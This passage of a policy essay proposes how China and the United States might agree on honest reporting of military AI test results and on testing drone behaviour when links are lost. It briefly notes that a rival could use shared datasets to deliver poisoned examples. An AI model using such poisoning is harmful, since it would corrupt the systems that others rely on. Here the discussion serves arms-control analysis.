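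A modest agreement could cover how militaries report test results. A military that quoted only the random-split score on NUDT's vehicle dataset, and not the far lower score in new scenes, would mislead everyone, including its own commanders, even though the score was accurate. A common standard could require testers to state how the test scenes differed from the training data, how many trials were independent and whether an opponent was trying to deceive the system. These disclosures would not reveal the images or the weapon's weak points.

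Sharing test data would be much harder. A rival could obviously use a shared dataset to deliver poisoned examples, and articles like Conti's give Chinese officers a reason to refuse it.

Tests of how drones handle lost radio links, cancelled attacks and geographical limits would be the easiest place for China and the United States to start cooperating. Both would benefit if a drone that lost its link near the other country's ships flew home instead of attacking. By contrast, the United States has no interest in helping a Chinese missile recognise American ships more reliably. Neither side could verify what the other did in secret, but each would still have safer drones if it ran the tests honestly on its own.
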